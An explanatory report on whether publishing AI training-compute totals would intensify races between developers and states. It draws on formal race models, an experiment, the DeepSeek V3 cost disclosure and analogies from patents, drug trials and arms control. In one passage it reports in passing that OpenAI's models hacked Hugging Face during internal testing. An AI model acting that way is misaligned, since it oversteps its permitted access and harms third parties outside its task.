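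A threshold of 10^25 FLOP would reduce that problem for a while, but estimates of algorithmic progress differ too widely to say exactly how long. If efficiency triples every year, a tenfold cut in the threshold offsets about two years of progress. If it grows 60-fold a year, the rate that the LessWrong post proposes for developers catching up with an existing model, the cut offsets less than seven months. The longer period is more plausible, because the commenter who singled out Llama 3.1 and Grok-3 thought those two inefficient models had inflated the higher rate. At the threefold rate, an ability that takes 7 × 10^25 FLOP today would fall below the lower threshold in under two years.

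Repeatedly lowering the threshold would extend reporting to companies with fewer resources. Heim and Koessler warn that even a fixed threshold reaches such companies as computing gets cheaper, which is a reason to raise it. Anthropic's proposal avoids most of this conflict by applying the lower threshold only to large developers. Whether a company must report would then depend more on its size and less on its training compute.

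## In theory, do competitors race harder when they can see each other's position?

A published compute total would help a rival judge how far ahead or behind it is. People who worry about racing also assume that competitors who know their position will cut corners on safety to improve it. In most formal models that economists and political scientists have used to test this assumption, rivals who can see each other's position cut more corners when they are close together and fewer when they are far apart, so publishing everyone's position can make a race safer or more dangerous. The best-known warning against giving competitors this information comes from a model in which the slightest advantage guarantees victory, and even in that model the warning doesn't always hold.

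### Capability, safety and enmity

That warning appears in a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams competing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so

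score = c − s

The team with the highest score builds its AI first. Its project succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The other teams never finish, so their precautions don't affect the outcome.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

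Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, µ, with every value equally likely. Abandoning all precautions adds 1 to a team's score, so cutting corners matters more when µ is small. If µ is 10, most gaps between teams are too wide to close that way. If µ is 0.5, a team that drops all its precautions will beat any rival that keeps all of its own.

### When both teams can see the gap

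Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard can win only by choosing a level below s − Δ. Its project would then succeed with a probability of just under s − Δ. If it lets the leader win instead, it gets 1 − e whenever the leader's project succeeds, which is worth (1 − e) × s on average. The laggard therefore gains nothing by overtaking as long as

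(1 − e) × s ≥ s − Δ, or more simply, s ≤ Δ ÷ e

The leader wants to be as safe as it can, because its safety level, s, is also its chance of success. It picks the highest s that keeps the laggard from overtaking it. That level is the lead divided by the enmity (Δ ÷ e), or 1 if the lead is larger than the enmity. Armstrong and colleagues reach the same formula.

| Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
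|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 20% |

The laggard never wins this race, but it creates the danger because the leader would lose if it took any more care. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, for example, the laggard lowers its safety level to 0.2, which is just enough to draw level with a leader whose safety level is 0.4.

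To get the overall risk, one averages over all the gaps that could occur. For µ = 2 and e = 1, small gaps are likelier than large ones, and a leader more than 1 ahead is completely safe, so

risk = ∫₀¹ (1 − Δ) × (2 − Δ)/2 dΔ = 5/12, or about 42%

The general formula in the paper gives the same figure.

### Ignorance, private knowledge and public knowledge

Armstrong and colleagues compare this public race with two others. In one, nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, so all n teams choose the same safety, µ ÷ (e × n). In the other, each team knows only its own capability, x, and chooses x ÷ (e × n − e + 1). Both formulas have a maximum of 1. For two teams, they produce these risks of disaster:

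| What the teams know | µ = 2, e = 1 | µ = 0.5, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 50% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 78% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Total ignorance is the safest condition in both columns, and Armstrong and colleagues conclude in their summary that danger increases as teams know more about each other and themselves. But a disclosure law can't bring about total ignorance, because a company already knows how much compute it has used and how well its models perform. Armstrong and colleagues thought ignorance described AI research fairly well in 2013, when organisations knew their resources but not how hard the problem was.

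The bottom two rows are the useful comparison for a law on publishing compute, and which of them is safer depends on the column. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take risks, so disaster is likely mainly when every team is weak. When capabilities are public, even a strong leader takes risks if another team is close behind. If µ is large, private knowledge is safer, because it is much rarer for every team to be weak than for the top two to be close. If µ is small, nearly every team has reason to take risks, and public knowledge is safer because a team with a clear lead can see that it needs fewer of them.

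With two teams and an enmity of 0.5, publication is safer when µ is below 5/3, and secrecy is safer when µ is above it. With an enmity of 1, the two are equally dangerous until µ passes 1, after which secrecy is safer. The paper's summary leaves out the exception, stated in the body, that publication can be safer when capability counts for little and enmity is low.

The number of teams can matter more than what they know about each other's capabilities. For µ = 2 and e = 1, having five teams instead of two would raise the risk to about 67%, whether capabilities are public or private. In the public race, the risk rises because the runner-up is usually closer to the leader.

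### When the better team can lose

In that model the highest score always wins. Real research involves luck, and Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add it to a race between two states. A state's chance of winning depends on its lead in score and on the decisiveness of the race, m:

chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−m × lead in score))

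The parameter m sets how much a lead in score affects a state's chance of winning. When m is 0, both states are equally likely to win, whatever their scores. A state with a lead of 0.2 wins 55% of the time when m is 1, 77% when m is 6 and 98% when m is 20. As m grows without limit, the model approaches the earlier one, in which the state with the higher score always wins.

In this model, states compete less when they learn that the gap between their capabilities is wide, because the laggard has little hope of catching up and the leader has little to fear. When they learn that the gap is narrow, they cut corners drastically. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the first effect is stronger unless the race is very decisive. In their main example, where µ is 1.44 and enmity is 0.9, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge when decisiveness (m) is below 6 and more dangerous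 when it is above 6.

Decisiveness matters so much because rivals that can see each other's position tend to end up with nearly equal scores, where a little extra performance changes the odds most. At a tie, a state that lowers its safety by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by m/4 percentage points. That is five points when m is 20 and half a point when m is 2, so both states have much less reason to lower their safety in a less decisive race. Without public information, the scores are usually further apart, and behaviour changes more slowly as m falls.

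The earlier warning therefore holds only in a special case, and it can be weak even there. With the main example's settings, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas for a completely decisive race give a risk of about 49.5% under both public and private knowledge. Emery-Xu's team confirms the other half of the earlier result, that states that don't know even their own capability are at least as safe as states that do.

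It is hard to judge whether AI development is decisive in this sense. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect low decisiveness in new fields, where nobody knows which approach will work, and high decisiveness near the end of a race or when a technology is a new version of an existing one. Training a larger model by familiar methods suggests high decisiveness. OpenAI's gains from reinforcement learning point to low decisiveness, since a developer with a better base model but without that technique would have fallen behind. If AI takes over AI research, a small lead could become decisive, and publishing developers' exact positions would then be riskier than it is now.

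### Do distant rivals really relax?

The calming effect partly depends on the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face during internal testing, so an AI developer can do harm without winning the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider a race in which the loser's precautions count towards overall safety. Each state's caution then slows only that state, but the safety benefit is shared with its rival, so each takes less care. If winner and loser contribute equally and enmity is 0.9, states that know nothing about capabilities choose a safety level 45% lower than when only the winner's precautions count, unless they would otherwise have been completely safe. The risk also rises under private and public knowledge.

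An experiment with 338 people gives a further reason for doubt. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), participants raced in pairs for at least five rounds. In each round, a participant could develop safely and advance one step, or unsafely and advance one and a half. Unsafe moves earned more immediately but made a setback more likely for a participant who won or tied. Those who fell behind chose unsafe moves more often, while those ahead chose them less often.

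A leader who relaxes fits the models, but a laggard who takes more risks is less reassuring if its accidents can hurt everyone. The evidence for this pattern is fairly weak, because the researchers looked for it after the data had failed to support their planned hypotheses, and the effect of race position was statistically significant in only one of their two fullest analyses. They also didn't compare visible races with hidden ones.

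A more robust finding was that participants tended to develop unsafely after seeing their opponent do so. This finding is more about a rival's conduct, which a published safety framework describes, than about its position, which a compute total might indicate. If real developers behave similarly, evidence that a competitor is being careful could reduce corner-cutting even when disclosing its compute total would not.

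### Openness about code and openness about capability

Bostrom, who co-wrote the first model, returned to openness four years later. *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) separates openness about code and scientific methods from openness about what AI systems can do. Sharing code and methods brings competitors closer together, since they can all use the same algorithms. In a close race, a leading developer that needed six more months to make a finished system controllable might have to give up its lead to do that work. It would face the same problem if the safe version ran a hundred times slower than the unsafe one. With enough competitors near the front, at least one would probably go ahead without the safeguards.

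Openness about capabilities lets others see the gap between competitors, even if it doesn't close it. Bostrom thinks this could help society prepare, improve forecasts of when control problems will become serious, and show a government when and where to intervene. He also notes that in some models it risks making the race worse. He doesn't settle which effect is larger, but mentions that disclosures could go only to selected audiences, as a confidential filing does.

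Publishing a compute total is closer to openness about capability, because it doesn't reveal an algorithm. It could still narrow the gap between competitors slightly by showing that a more efficient method exists. Bostrom points out that once everyone has the same algorithms, differences in performance come mainly from computing power and data. Compute totals would then be a much better guide to who is ahead than they are while companies keep their best methods secret.

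### From exact capability to a compute figure

In the public versions of both race models, every competitor knows the others' capabilities exactly. A compute total is a much rougher signal. Suppose, for illustration, that one unit of capability in the model corresponds to ten times as much effective compute, meaning compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Company A reports 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP and company B reports 10^26, so A seems to lead by about 0.5. The real lead depends on their methods:

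| Whose methods are twice as efficient? | A's real lead | A's safety if both know the real lead (e = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| A's | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B's | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The same pair of figures can therefore understate or overstate a lead. Even with equal efficiency, A's lead could be anywhere from 0.24 to 0.77, because the EU allows a 30% error in each total.

Misreading the figures can be more dangerous than knowing the truth. If both companies believe A's lead is 0.5, the formulas give A a safety level of 0.5 and B a level of 0. If A's real lead is 0.8, A wins with a 50% risk of disaster, when it could have stayed ahead with a 20% risk. If the real lead is 0.2, B accidentally overtakes A with no precautions and disaster is certain, whereas the risk would have been 80% with accurate information.

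Experienced developers would allow for differences in efficiency and check the reported compute totals against released models' test scores, so the totals would mislead them mainly about models that nobody outside the company has tried. Armstrong and colleagues mention uncertain, "fuzzy" information as a possible refinement but leave it out of their model. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck to the race but not errors in what states know about each other.

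A public list of models above a compute threshold reveals even less, only whether each model is above the threshold, but in theory it can still do harm. Suppose there are two teams with µ = 2 and e = 1, and a list names every team whose capability is above 1. If it names both, each team learns that its rival's capability, like its own, is between 1 and 2. Only the difference between scores decides the race, so the teams behave as if their capabilities were between 0 and 1, and the private-knowledge formula gives a risk of 67%. The risk is the same if the list names neither.

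Those two cases make up half of all races, so they contribute 33 percentage points to the overall risk. That equals the total risk when nobody publishes anything. Any risk from the other races, where only one team is on the list, adds to that. At these settings, even a yes-or-no list cannot make the race safer than secrecy, because closely matched teams learn from it that they might be close.

The calculation assumes that the list sorts teams by capability and that teams learn something new from it. A compute threshold is a poor way to sort teams by capability, and teams learn something new mainly when the list includes a competitor they didn't expect.

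### Rivals that can slow down

Both race models fix each competitor's capability at the start and award a single prize at the end. AI companies instead release one model after another, earn money while they are behind and can change their pace. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI developers to slow down so that safety research could catch up. The heads of several competitors soon supported him, according to Fudenberg and Koh (2026). *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, their paper, examines when profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government forcing them to.

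In one model, two firms choose how fast to develop at every moment. Each earns more as its own capability grows and less as its rival's does. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and whenever the more advanced firm gets ahead of it, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If the risk is low enough, they always race. If it is high, each has reason to hold back even against a rival that races. At intermediate levels of risk, either racing or restraint can last, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

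Visibility helps firms hold back in that middle range, because each firm expects its rival to see if it speeds up and start racing too. But companies use new models internally before they release them, so a firm can speed up unseen. If safety research advances at half of a firm's top speed and a model stays hidden for six months, a firm that speeds up can gain a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival reacts. Fudenberg and Koh show that, over much of the middle range, firms keep holding back only if this delay is short enough. They suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, perhaps through independent evaluators who work inside the company.

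This is almost the opposite of the 2013 warning, because here firms can respond to each other. Secrecy protects a competitor that has already decided to race, but it also stops two competitors from checking that neither is racing. A confidential filing would allow that check only if the authority told each firm whether the other was keeping its promise.

Compute totals would be an unreliable way to check whether a firm is still holding back. The start of an enormous training run might show that the firm had stopped, but the absence of one proves little, since a company can also advance through better methods, as Anthropic said it had done with most of its 2026 models.

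*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), an earlier paper by the same economists, considers firms that stop permanently instead of slowing down. In its model, a firm learns that its rival has stopped only after a random delay. If the average delay is too long, a firm loses so much by stopping first that both may race until a disaster occurs. As detection becomes very fast, they stop close to where they would with perfect information. In one example, the critical average delay is 15 units of the model's time, which the paper doesn't convert into months or years.

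Faster detection can also do harm when firms doubt that their rivals would ever stop. If a firm would quickly detect its rival stopping, it loses little by waiting for the rival to stop first. When both firms reason this way, neither stops. In an example where each firm thinks there is only about an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop, a simultaneous stop becomes impossible to sustain once the average detection delay falls below about 2.3 units, but stopping first becomes worthwhile only below about 0.6. A modest improvement in transparency could therefore be worse than none, while a large one could help.

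These models also simplify. Each has only two firms, and any information a firm gets about its rival's progress or decision to stop is accurate. Still, they show how much the earlier results depended on assuming fixed capabilities and a single prize.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also models a race to finish first, but lets each firm divide scarce resources between speed and safety. The firms are racing to build artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can. In the model, giving every firm more resources always brings the technology sooner, but it can make a disaster either more or less likely once the technology arrives, depending on the size of the market. If compute is one of those resources, a larger total doesn't by itself show that a firm is being reckless. A report on how much compute went to safety work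 would be more informative.

### A regulator that acts on what it learns

Neither of the two models that compare private and public knowledge includes a regulator, although informing one is the main purpose of a compute report. Adding a regulator to the two-team race can greatly reduce the risk of disaster. Suppose the lead is 0.2 and the enmity is 1, so the leader would normally choose a safety of 0.2. If a regulator forbids either team to go below 0.6, the laggard can no longer threaten to go below that, so the leader can raise its own safety to 0.8 and still win. The risk of disaster then falls from 80% to 20%.

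The leader ends up safer than the rule requires because the rule binds its rival too. For this to work, both teams must believe that the authority would catch a violation, so the authority has to examine their safety practices. A compute total doesn't describe those practices, though it can help the authority decide which companies to inspect. The authority doesn't have to publish anything about the teams' capabilities.

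Such a minimum could restrain companies under the same law. It would restrain rival states much less, because no authority can inspect them all and enforce a common standard. They would have to rely on a treaty or on watching each other, so what each learns about the other's progress matters more.

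## How have competitors and states reacted to disclosed figures?

The best-documented reaction to a published training figure came in January 2025, a month after the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that the final training of its V3 model had cost $5.6 million. Investors sold shares in chip makers, OpenAI promised faster releases, and American politicians called for tighter export controls. The figure probably explains only part of this reaction, because DeepSeek had also just released a free model that rivalled OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek published the figure voluntarily, and there is no public evidence that a mandatory compute report has ever changed a rival's plans. There are longer records of how competitors use information disclosed through patents, company accounts, drug trials and arms control, though none of these disclosures closely resembles a compute total.

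### What DeepSeek published and what it left out

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 with an unusually detailed technical report. The company said it trained the model on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips for a total of 2.788 million chip-hours, or a little under two months. It estimated the cost at $5.576 million, assuming a rental price of $2 per chip-hour.

The report also gave both inputs for estimating training compute, 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens:

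C ≈ 6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That total is about a third of the EU threshold and 3% of the American ones. The chip-hours fit it. At 10^15 operations a second, the chips would have performed 10^25 operations in that time, so they ran at about 33% of that speed, which is plausible for a large run. This shows that the figures are consistent with each other, but not that they are true. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, pointed out that outsiders could verify the model's size but not the number of tokens it was trained on.

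DeepSeek's figure was striking compared with those for American models. Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million chip-hours to train, about 11 times as many as DeepSeek V3, and performed no better despite using better chips, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025). The gap looked wider in dollars. Marco Taboga, an economist at the Bank of Italy, cites an estimate of $170 million for training Llama, 30 times DeepSeek's figure, in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). But at DeepSeek's assumed price of $2 an hour, Llama's chip-hours would have cost only $62 million. Much of the apparent difference in efficiency therefore came from pricing the same kind of work differently.

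DeepSeek stated that its $5.6 million figure covered only the official training run and excluded earlier research and experiments on the model's design, algorithms and data. Many readers overlooked this. The Interconnects newsletter article *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* blamed the confusion on the public's reaction, since the company had been explicit. Heise's *DeepSeek* reported that the analysis firm SemiAnalysis thought the figure was probably only a small part of the total cost.

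Amodei cited unconfirmed reports that DeepSeek owned 50,000 chips of the same generation as those used to train V3, and he valued them at about $1 billion. If the reports were right, V3 was trained on about 4% of the company's chips, and a competitor who took the $5.6 million reported for training V3 as the cost of catching up would have badly underestimated it.

### The reaction came a month later

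Specialists noticed DeepSeek's V3 as soon as it appeared. Amodei considered it the company's real innovation and wrote that Anthropic had noticed it at the time. Financial markets did not react to the figure until late January.

On 20 January DeepSeek released R1, which it made by training V3 further in reasoning. R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on tests of mathematics and science. Anyone could download it, and DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million tokens of output, compared with $60 for o1-preview. The $5.6 million that people quoted was for V3. DeepSeek later put the cost of R1's reinforcement learning at about $294,000.

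The wider public took another week to react. *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026) dates the peak of attention to 27 January, by which time DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT at the top of Apple's American app store. Nvidia lost 17% of its market value that day, about $590 billion. Investors reasoned that if companies could train good models so cheaply, they would need fewer chips. People who worry about an AI race instead expect a rival's disclosure to increase spending on compute.

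AI companies responded by competing harder. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he would bring forward some releases in response to DeepSeek's "impressive model" (Nolan, 2025, *Trump calls DeepSeek a ‘wake-up call’ for U.S. tech*). Meta reportedly set up four "war rooms" of engineers to work out how DeepSeek had built it. OpenAI had cut its prices twice within days, according to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), and it launched its o3-mini reasoning model on 31 January. But it had already planned that launch for around the end of the month, so DeepSeek may have had little effect on the date.

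Altman's remark comes closest to evidence of racing in this episode, but he was praising the model, and a strong new competitor gives a company reason to hurry whatever that competitor spent. Meta's reported response is more closely related to the figure, because its engineers wanted to know how DeepSeek had achieved so much with so few resources. DeepSeek made this easier to work out by publishing its methods and the model itself.

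Political leaders also treated the release as a reason to compete. President Trump called it a "wake-up call" for American industry, but he welcomed cheaper AI and hoped American companies could find the same solution instead of "spending billions and billions". Meyer (2025), writing in Fortune, thought the news had blindsided the administration as much as investors. The law firm Mintz (2025) reported that lawmakers and technology companies called for tariffs on imported chips and stronger controls on chip exports.

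Not every move made around this time should be counted as a response. The $500 billion Stargate data-centre project and Meta's plan to spend $65 billion were both announced a few days before the market fell. The US administration restricted sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China, in April 2025 but relented in July.

### Separating the figure from the model

Taboga's study offers a rough way to separate the effect of the cost claim from the effect of the model's quality. In July 2026 another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, released Kimi K3. Like R1, it was close to the best American models, and Moonshot planned to let anyone download it. Moonshot did not claim that K3 was unusually cheap to train, and K3's price advantage was much smaller than R1's. Its price per token was about half that of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but it used so many tokens that running a standard set of tests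 on it cost only 29% less.

| Change in price | After DeepSeek R1 (24–27 January 2025) | After Kimi K3 (15–17 July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 index | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 index | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| SOX index of chip companies | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Zhipu AI (Chinese AI developer) | Not yet listed | −35.1% |
| MiniMax (Chinese AI developer) | Not yet listed | −17.1% |

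The broad market fell by the same amount after R1 and K3, but chip suppliers lost the most after R1, while Moonshot's closest competitors lost the most after K3. Taboga concludes that investors took R1 as news about how much computing AI needs, and K3 as news that another capable supplier had arrived.

He describes this pattern without claiming to prove its cause. Companies were reporting earnings in both periods, and in July 2026 investors were already revaluing chip shares and the conflict between the United States and Iran had flared up again. Nobody can tell how Zhipu and MiniMax shares would have fared in January 2025, because they were not yet trading. Investors in 2026 had also seen demand for chips hold up after DeepSeek, which may have made them less easily alarmed.

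The comparison also can't separate the effect of the training figure from that of R1's low price. DeepSeek charged very little for using the model, and since anyone could run it on rented chips, outsiders could check that the price was realistic. That price may have persuaded investors more than an unaudited training cost did. The month's delay supports this reading, since the figure had little visible effect while only specialists were discussing it and became major news once people could try a strong, cheap model themselves.

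### What rivals did with the savings

Amodei thought investors had drawn the wrong conclusion. He estimated that the cost of training a model of a given ability falls about fourfold a year. He also judged V3 to be worse than the leading American models by about a factor of two in compute, so a cost eight times lower than that of the previous year's models would have been "on trend". He added that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, not billions.

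Amodei argued that more capable AI is worth so much to companies that they put any savings into training better models, so they would adopt DeepSeek's techniques and still spend as much as they had planned. He was defending a competitor of DeepSeek and a policy he had long supported, but later spending fits his prediction better than the investors' fears. Taboga reports that Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter ending in April 2025 to $82 billion a year later. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, weekly use grew from 0.53 trillion tokens in January 2025 to 58 trillion in July 2026. Use of the four leading American developers' closed models grew almost fortyfold, although their share of the total fell from 64% to 23%.

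This growth is evidence against the hope that a low published figure would calm competitors by showing that they need less compute. A company that learns of a more efficient method can use it to build the same model for less or a better model for the same money, and the leading developers mostly chose the better model. The growth doesn't show that DeepSeek's disclosure increased spending, because spending on AI was already rising quickly.

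Governments could also draw opposite conclusions about export controls from the same figure. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* treats DeepSeek's V3 as evidence that the controls cannot completely stop a country from building models near the frontier. Amodei argued that DeepSeek had plenty of chips, that the controls were never meant to block a few tens of thousands, and that the release made it more important to stop China from obtaining millions. Their disagreement depended less on the training figure, which both used, than on how many chips DeepSeek owned, which it had not published.

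### No known case involving a mandatory report

Mandatory reporting would not have produced DeepSeek's disclosure, because V3 used too little compute to require a notification to the EU or a report under the American rules. DeepSeek voluntarily published a flattering figure and was free to leave out the cost of its research.

Rivals might react less strongly to routine filings, some of them unflattering, than to a surprising announcement. But they might trust a figure more if the company could be fined for falsifying it.

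Neither the EU nor any American authority has published a compute total from a mandatory report, so the reactions of competitors and states to such a disclosure haven't really been tested. The absence of a known reaction is therefore only weak evidence that mandatory reports are harmless. A competitor that learned of a filing through a leak would also have good reason to keep quiet about it.

### Patents, company accounts and drug trials

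Other industries have much more experience of compulsory disclosure. Until 1999, the US patent office kept an application secret until it granted the patent. The American Inventor's Protection Act of that year required it to publish most applications 18 months after filing. Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2023), in *Patent Publication and Innovation*, compared American patents with European patents on the same inventions, which the Act did not affect. They estimate that the Act brought disclosure forward by about a year and a half.

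After the change, later inventors cited the American patents more often and sooner. Patents in related but distant areas overlapped more, while very similar patents overlapped less. Applicants also abandoned fewer applications. Inventors therefore seem to have built on one another's ideas more and duplicated them less.

Hegde and colleagues also found that the Act led companies to spend more on research and development in fields where the patent office had taken longer to grant patents, by 4% for each standard deviation of extra delay. Companies in those fields had waited longer to see what others were inventing, so they learned more from early publication. In a column for CEPR, a network of economists, Hegde and colleagues used their findings to challenge a bill in Congress that would have restricted early publication. *Patent Publication and the Market for Ideas* (Hegde and Luo, 2018) found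 that earlier publication also shortened delays in licensing biomedical inventions by about ten months.

These results are encouraging for disclosure in general but are weak evidence about compute totals. A patent explains how an invention works and lets its owner stop others from copying it. A compute total gives rivals less to build on because it doesn't explain a method, and it doesn't protect the company that reveals it. Economists usually welcome higher research spending, such as the 4% rise, but in AI, where people fear a race, it could speed up that race if the extra money went into capability and not safety.

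Like compute totals, company accounts contain figures but no instructions. European countries require private companies above a certain size to publish fuller accounts, and the cut-offs differ between countries. Germany also began to enforce its rules much more strictly in the 2000s. *Reporting Regulation and Corporate Innovation* (2019), by Matthias Breuer, Christian Leuz and Steven Vanhaverbeke, uses both differences to compare similar businesses under different rules.

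"Reporting Regulation and Corporate Innovation" found that requiring companies to publish their financial statements discouraged innovation. The requirement imposed a proprietary cost, the loss a company suffers when competitors learn from what it discloses. Competitors, suppliers and customers gained some useful information, but not enough to make up for the loss across an industry. The remaining innovation became more concentrated in a few large companies.

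A leading AI developer might likewise invest less if a public figure helped rivals find and copy its advantage, because it would gain less from the next improvement. That would hurt the company and perhaps its customers, but it would slow progress at the frontier. Critics who say disclosure destroys the reward for innovation are therefore predicting something different from critics who say it speeds up a race. Both could be right if leaders invested less while laggards invested more.

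This comparison is also limited. The European rules affected many fairly small companies whose accounts showed how profitable a single line of business was. Leading AI developers are few and already closely watched, and their compute totals don't show how profitable they are.

Drug development gives the clearest example of rivals saving themselves wasted effort. In *Trials and Terminations* (2021), Joshua Krieger studied what drug companies did when a competitor abandoned a similar project. They were more than twice as likely to drop their own project if the failed drug aimed at the same market and used the same technology. The warning that the approach might not work influenced them more than the chance to win more of the market with one fewer competitor.

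Krieger's result concerns news of failure, however it became public, but compute laws reveal few failures. A developer that reports to the EU may leave failed experiments out of its total, even though knowing about them could save a rival a great deal of money. The total for a successful model shows that that amount of compute was enough, which is more likely to encourage a rival than to make it stop.

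### The missile gap

Competing states have fewer protections than competing companies, because no court enforces patents between them and no common authority keeps their secrets. The missile gap of 1957 to 1961 shows how states may act when they have to guess a rival's strength.

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket designed to carry a nuclear warhead between continents. American intelligence could see little of what the Soviets were building and relied heavily on estimates of what their factories could produce. In 1958 it judged that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles within a few years. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged such fears by boasting that his country was turning out missiles like sausages. John F. Kennedy made the supposed missile gap an issue in the 1960 presidential election.

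The first successful American spy satellite returned its photographs in August 1960. By September 1961, with more photographs, intelligence analysts had cut their estimate of Soviet intercontinental missile launchers to between 10 and 25, and the missile gap turned out to be in the United States' favor.

The Cold War missile gap supports the argument that secrecy can intensify a race by letting each side imagine the worst, but it is weaker evidence that accurate information ends one. The United States went on to build 1,000 Minuteman missiles even though it knew it was ahead. In October 1961 it also announced that it knew how weak the Soviet force was, and some historians think this helped persuade Khrushchev to put missiles in Cuba the following year. Disclosure may therefore lead a state that is shown to be behind to take risks to catch up.

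Computing is also harder to interpret than missiles. Analysts could judge roughly what a launcher could do from a photograph. When they see a large data centre, they can estimate its power supply and perhaps its number of chips, but they can't tell whether the chips are training a model or serving customers, or how efficient the training methods are. A compute total would answer only some of these questions. If American officials had known V3's total in advance, they would probably have underestimated the model, because they would have assumed that DeepSeek's methods were no better than Meta's.

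### When inspection reveals too much

Satellites can observe a state's weapons without its permission, but states that agree to limit their weapons usually need to see more than satellites can show. Each state then has to decide how much to reveal to the other. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman think this explains why so few arms control agreements exist. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) sets out Coe and Vaynman's argument and applies it to AI.

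An arms agreement needs enough inspection for each side to trust that the other is complying. But inspectors checking for a banned weapon may also learn what other weapons a country has and where it keeps them, which an enemy could use in an attack. If proving compliance takes more inspection than a state can safely allow, the two sides will keep arming even though both would be better off with a treaty.

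Inspecting a technology without exposing secrets is harder when its military and civilian versions look alike, because inspectors need to see more. It is also harder when the armed forces and the economy use the technology widely, because inspectors are more likely to come across secrets. General-purpose AI presents both difficulties, so Katzke and Futerman doubt that states could control it by treaty. They are more hopeful about artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that vastly exceeds human ability at nearly every intellectual task. They expect a project to build ASI to look different from ordinary civilian AI and to have no place in the economy until it succeeds. It would also need enormous data centres, which other states could monitor from space without learning more than they can already see.

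They also argue that inspection doesn't have to be perfect. In their account, both states would rather hold back than race, but each will race if it expects the other to. Suppose each gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 2 and the one that held back gets 0. If p is the probability that the other state holds back, then

value of holding back = 10p

value of racing = 2p + (1 − p) = 1 + p

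Holding back is better for a state when p, its confidence in its rival, is more than 1/9, or about 11%. Rough evidence, such as satellite images and a plausible compute report, might be enough.

That encouraging result depends on the state expecting to gain little by racing alone. If it put the value at 9.5 instead of 2, it would have to be 67% confident that its rival would not race. If it put the value above 10, it would race even if it were certain of its rival's restraint. Katzke and Futerman keep the value low by arguing that a state that won the race could still suffer a war, lose control of the superintelligence it built, or lose its democracy to whoever controlled that system. Supporters of an American race for superintelligence think winning would be worth far more, so they need much stronger proof of a rival's restraint, and perhaps no proof would be enough.

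A compute total doesn't reveal how a model works, what a military uses it for or where its weaknesses are. This lack of detail also makes it poor proof of compliance. An inspector who confirmed that one training run stayed under a limit would still need much more access to rule out other runs elsewhere.

Katzke and Futerman concede that control would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or needed much less compute. The prospect of needing less compute looks more serious now that Anthropic has trained some frontier models with less than 10^26 FLOP. A superintelligence project would probably still need large data centres for its experiments, but they might look like a commercial company's from outside.

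Secrecy would not necessarily make a state safe. Katzke and Futerman argue that if rival states' spies could penetrate an American superintelligence project, those states could keep up by stealing the results, and if the spies could not, the states might attack the project before it succeeded. This argument assumes that everyone expects superintelligence to bring decisive military power, so it is less relevant to the models companies report on today.

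### What happened in simulated AI races

Researchers have used a role-playing game, *Intelligence Rising*, to simulate states racing for superintelligence, which nobody has observed in reality. Teams play the American and Chinese governments and companies such as Microsoft and Tencent. They choose what research to pursue, whether to do it openly or in secret, and how to deal with one another. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes observations from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024.

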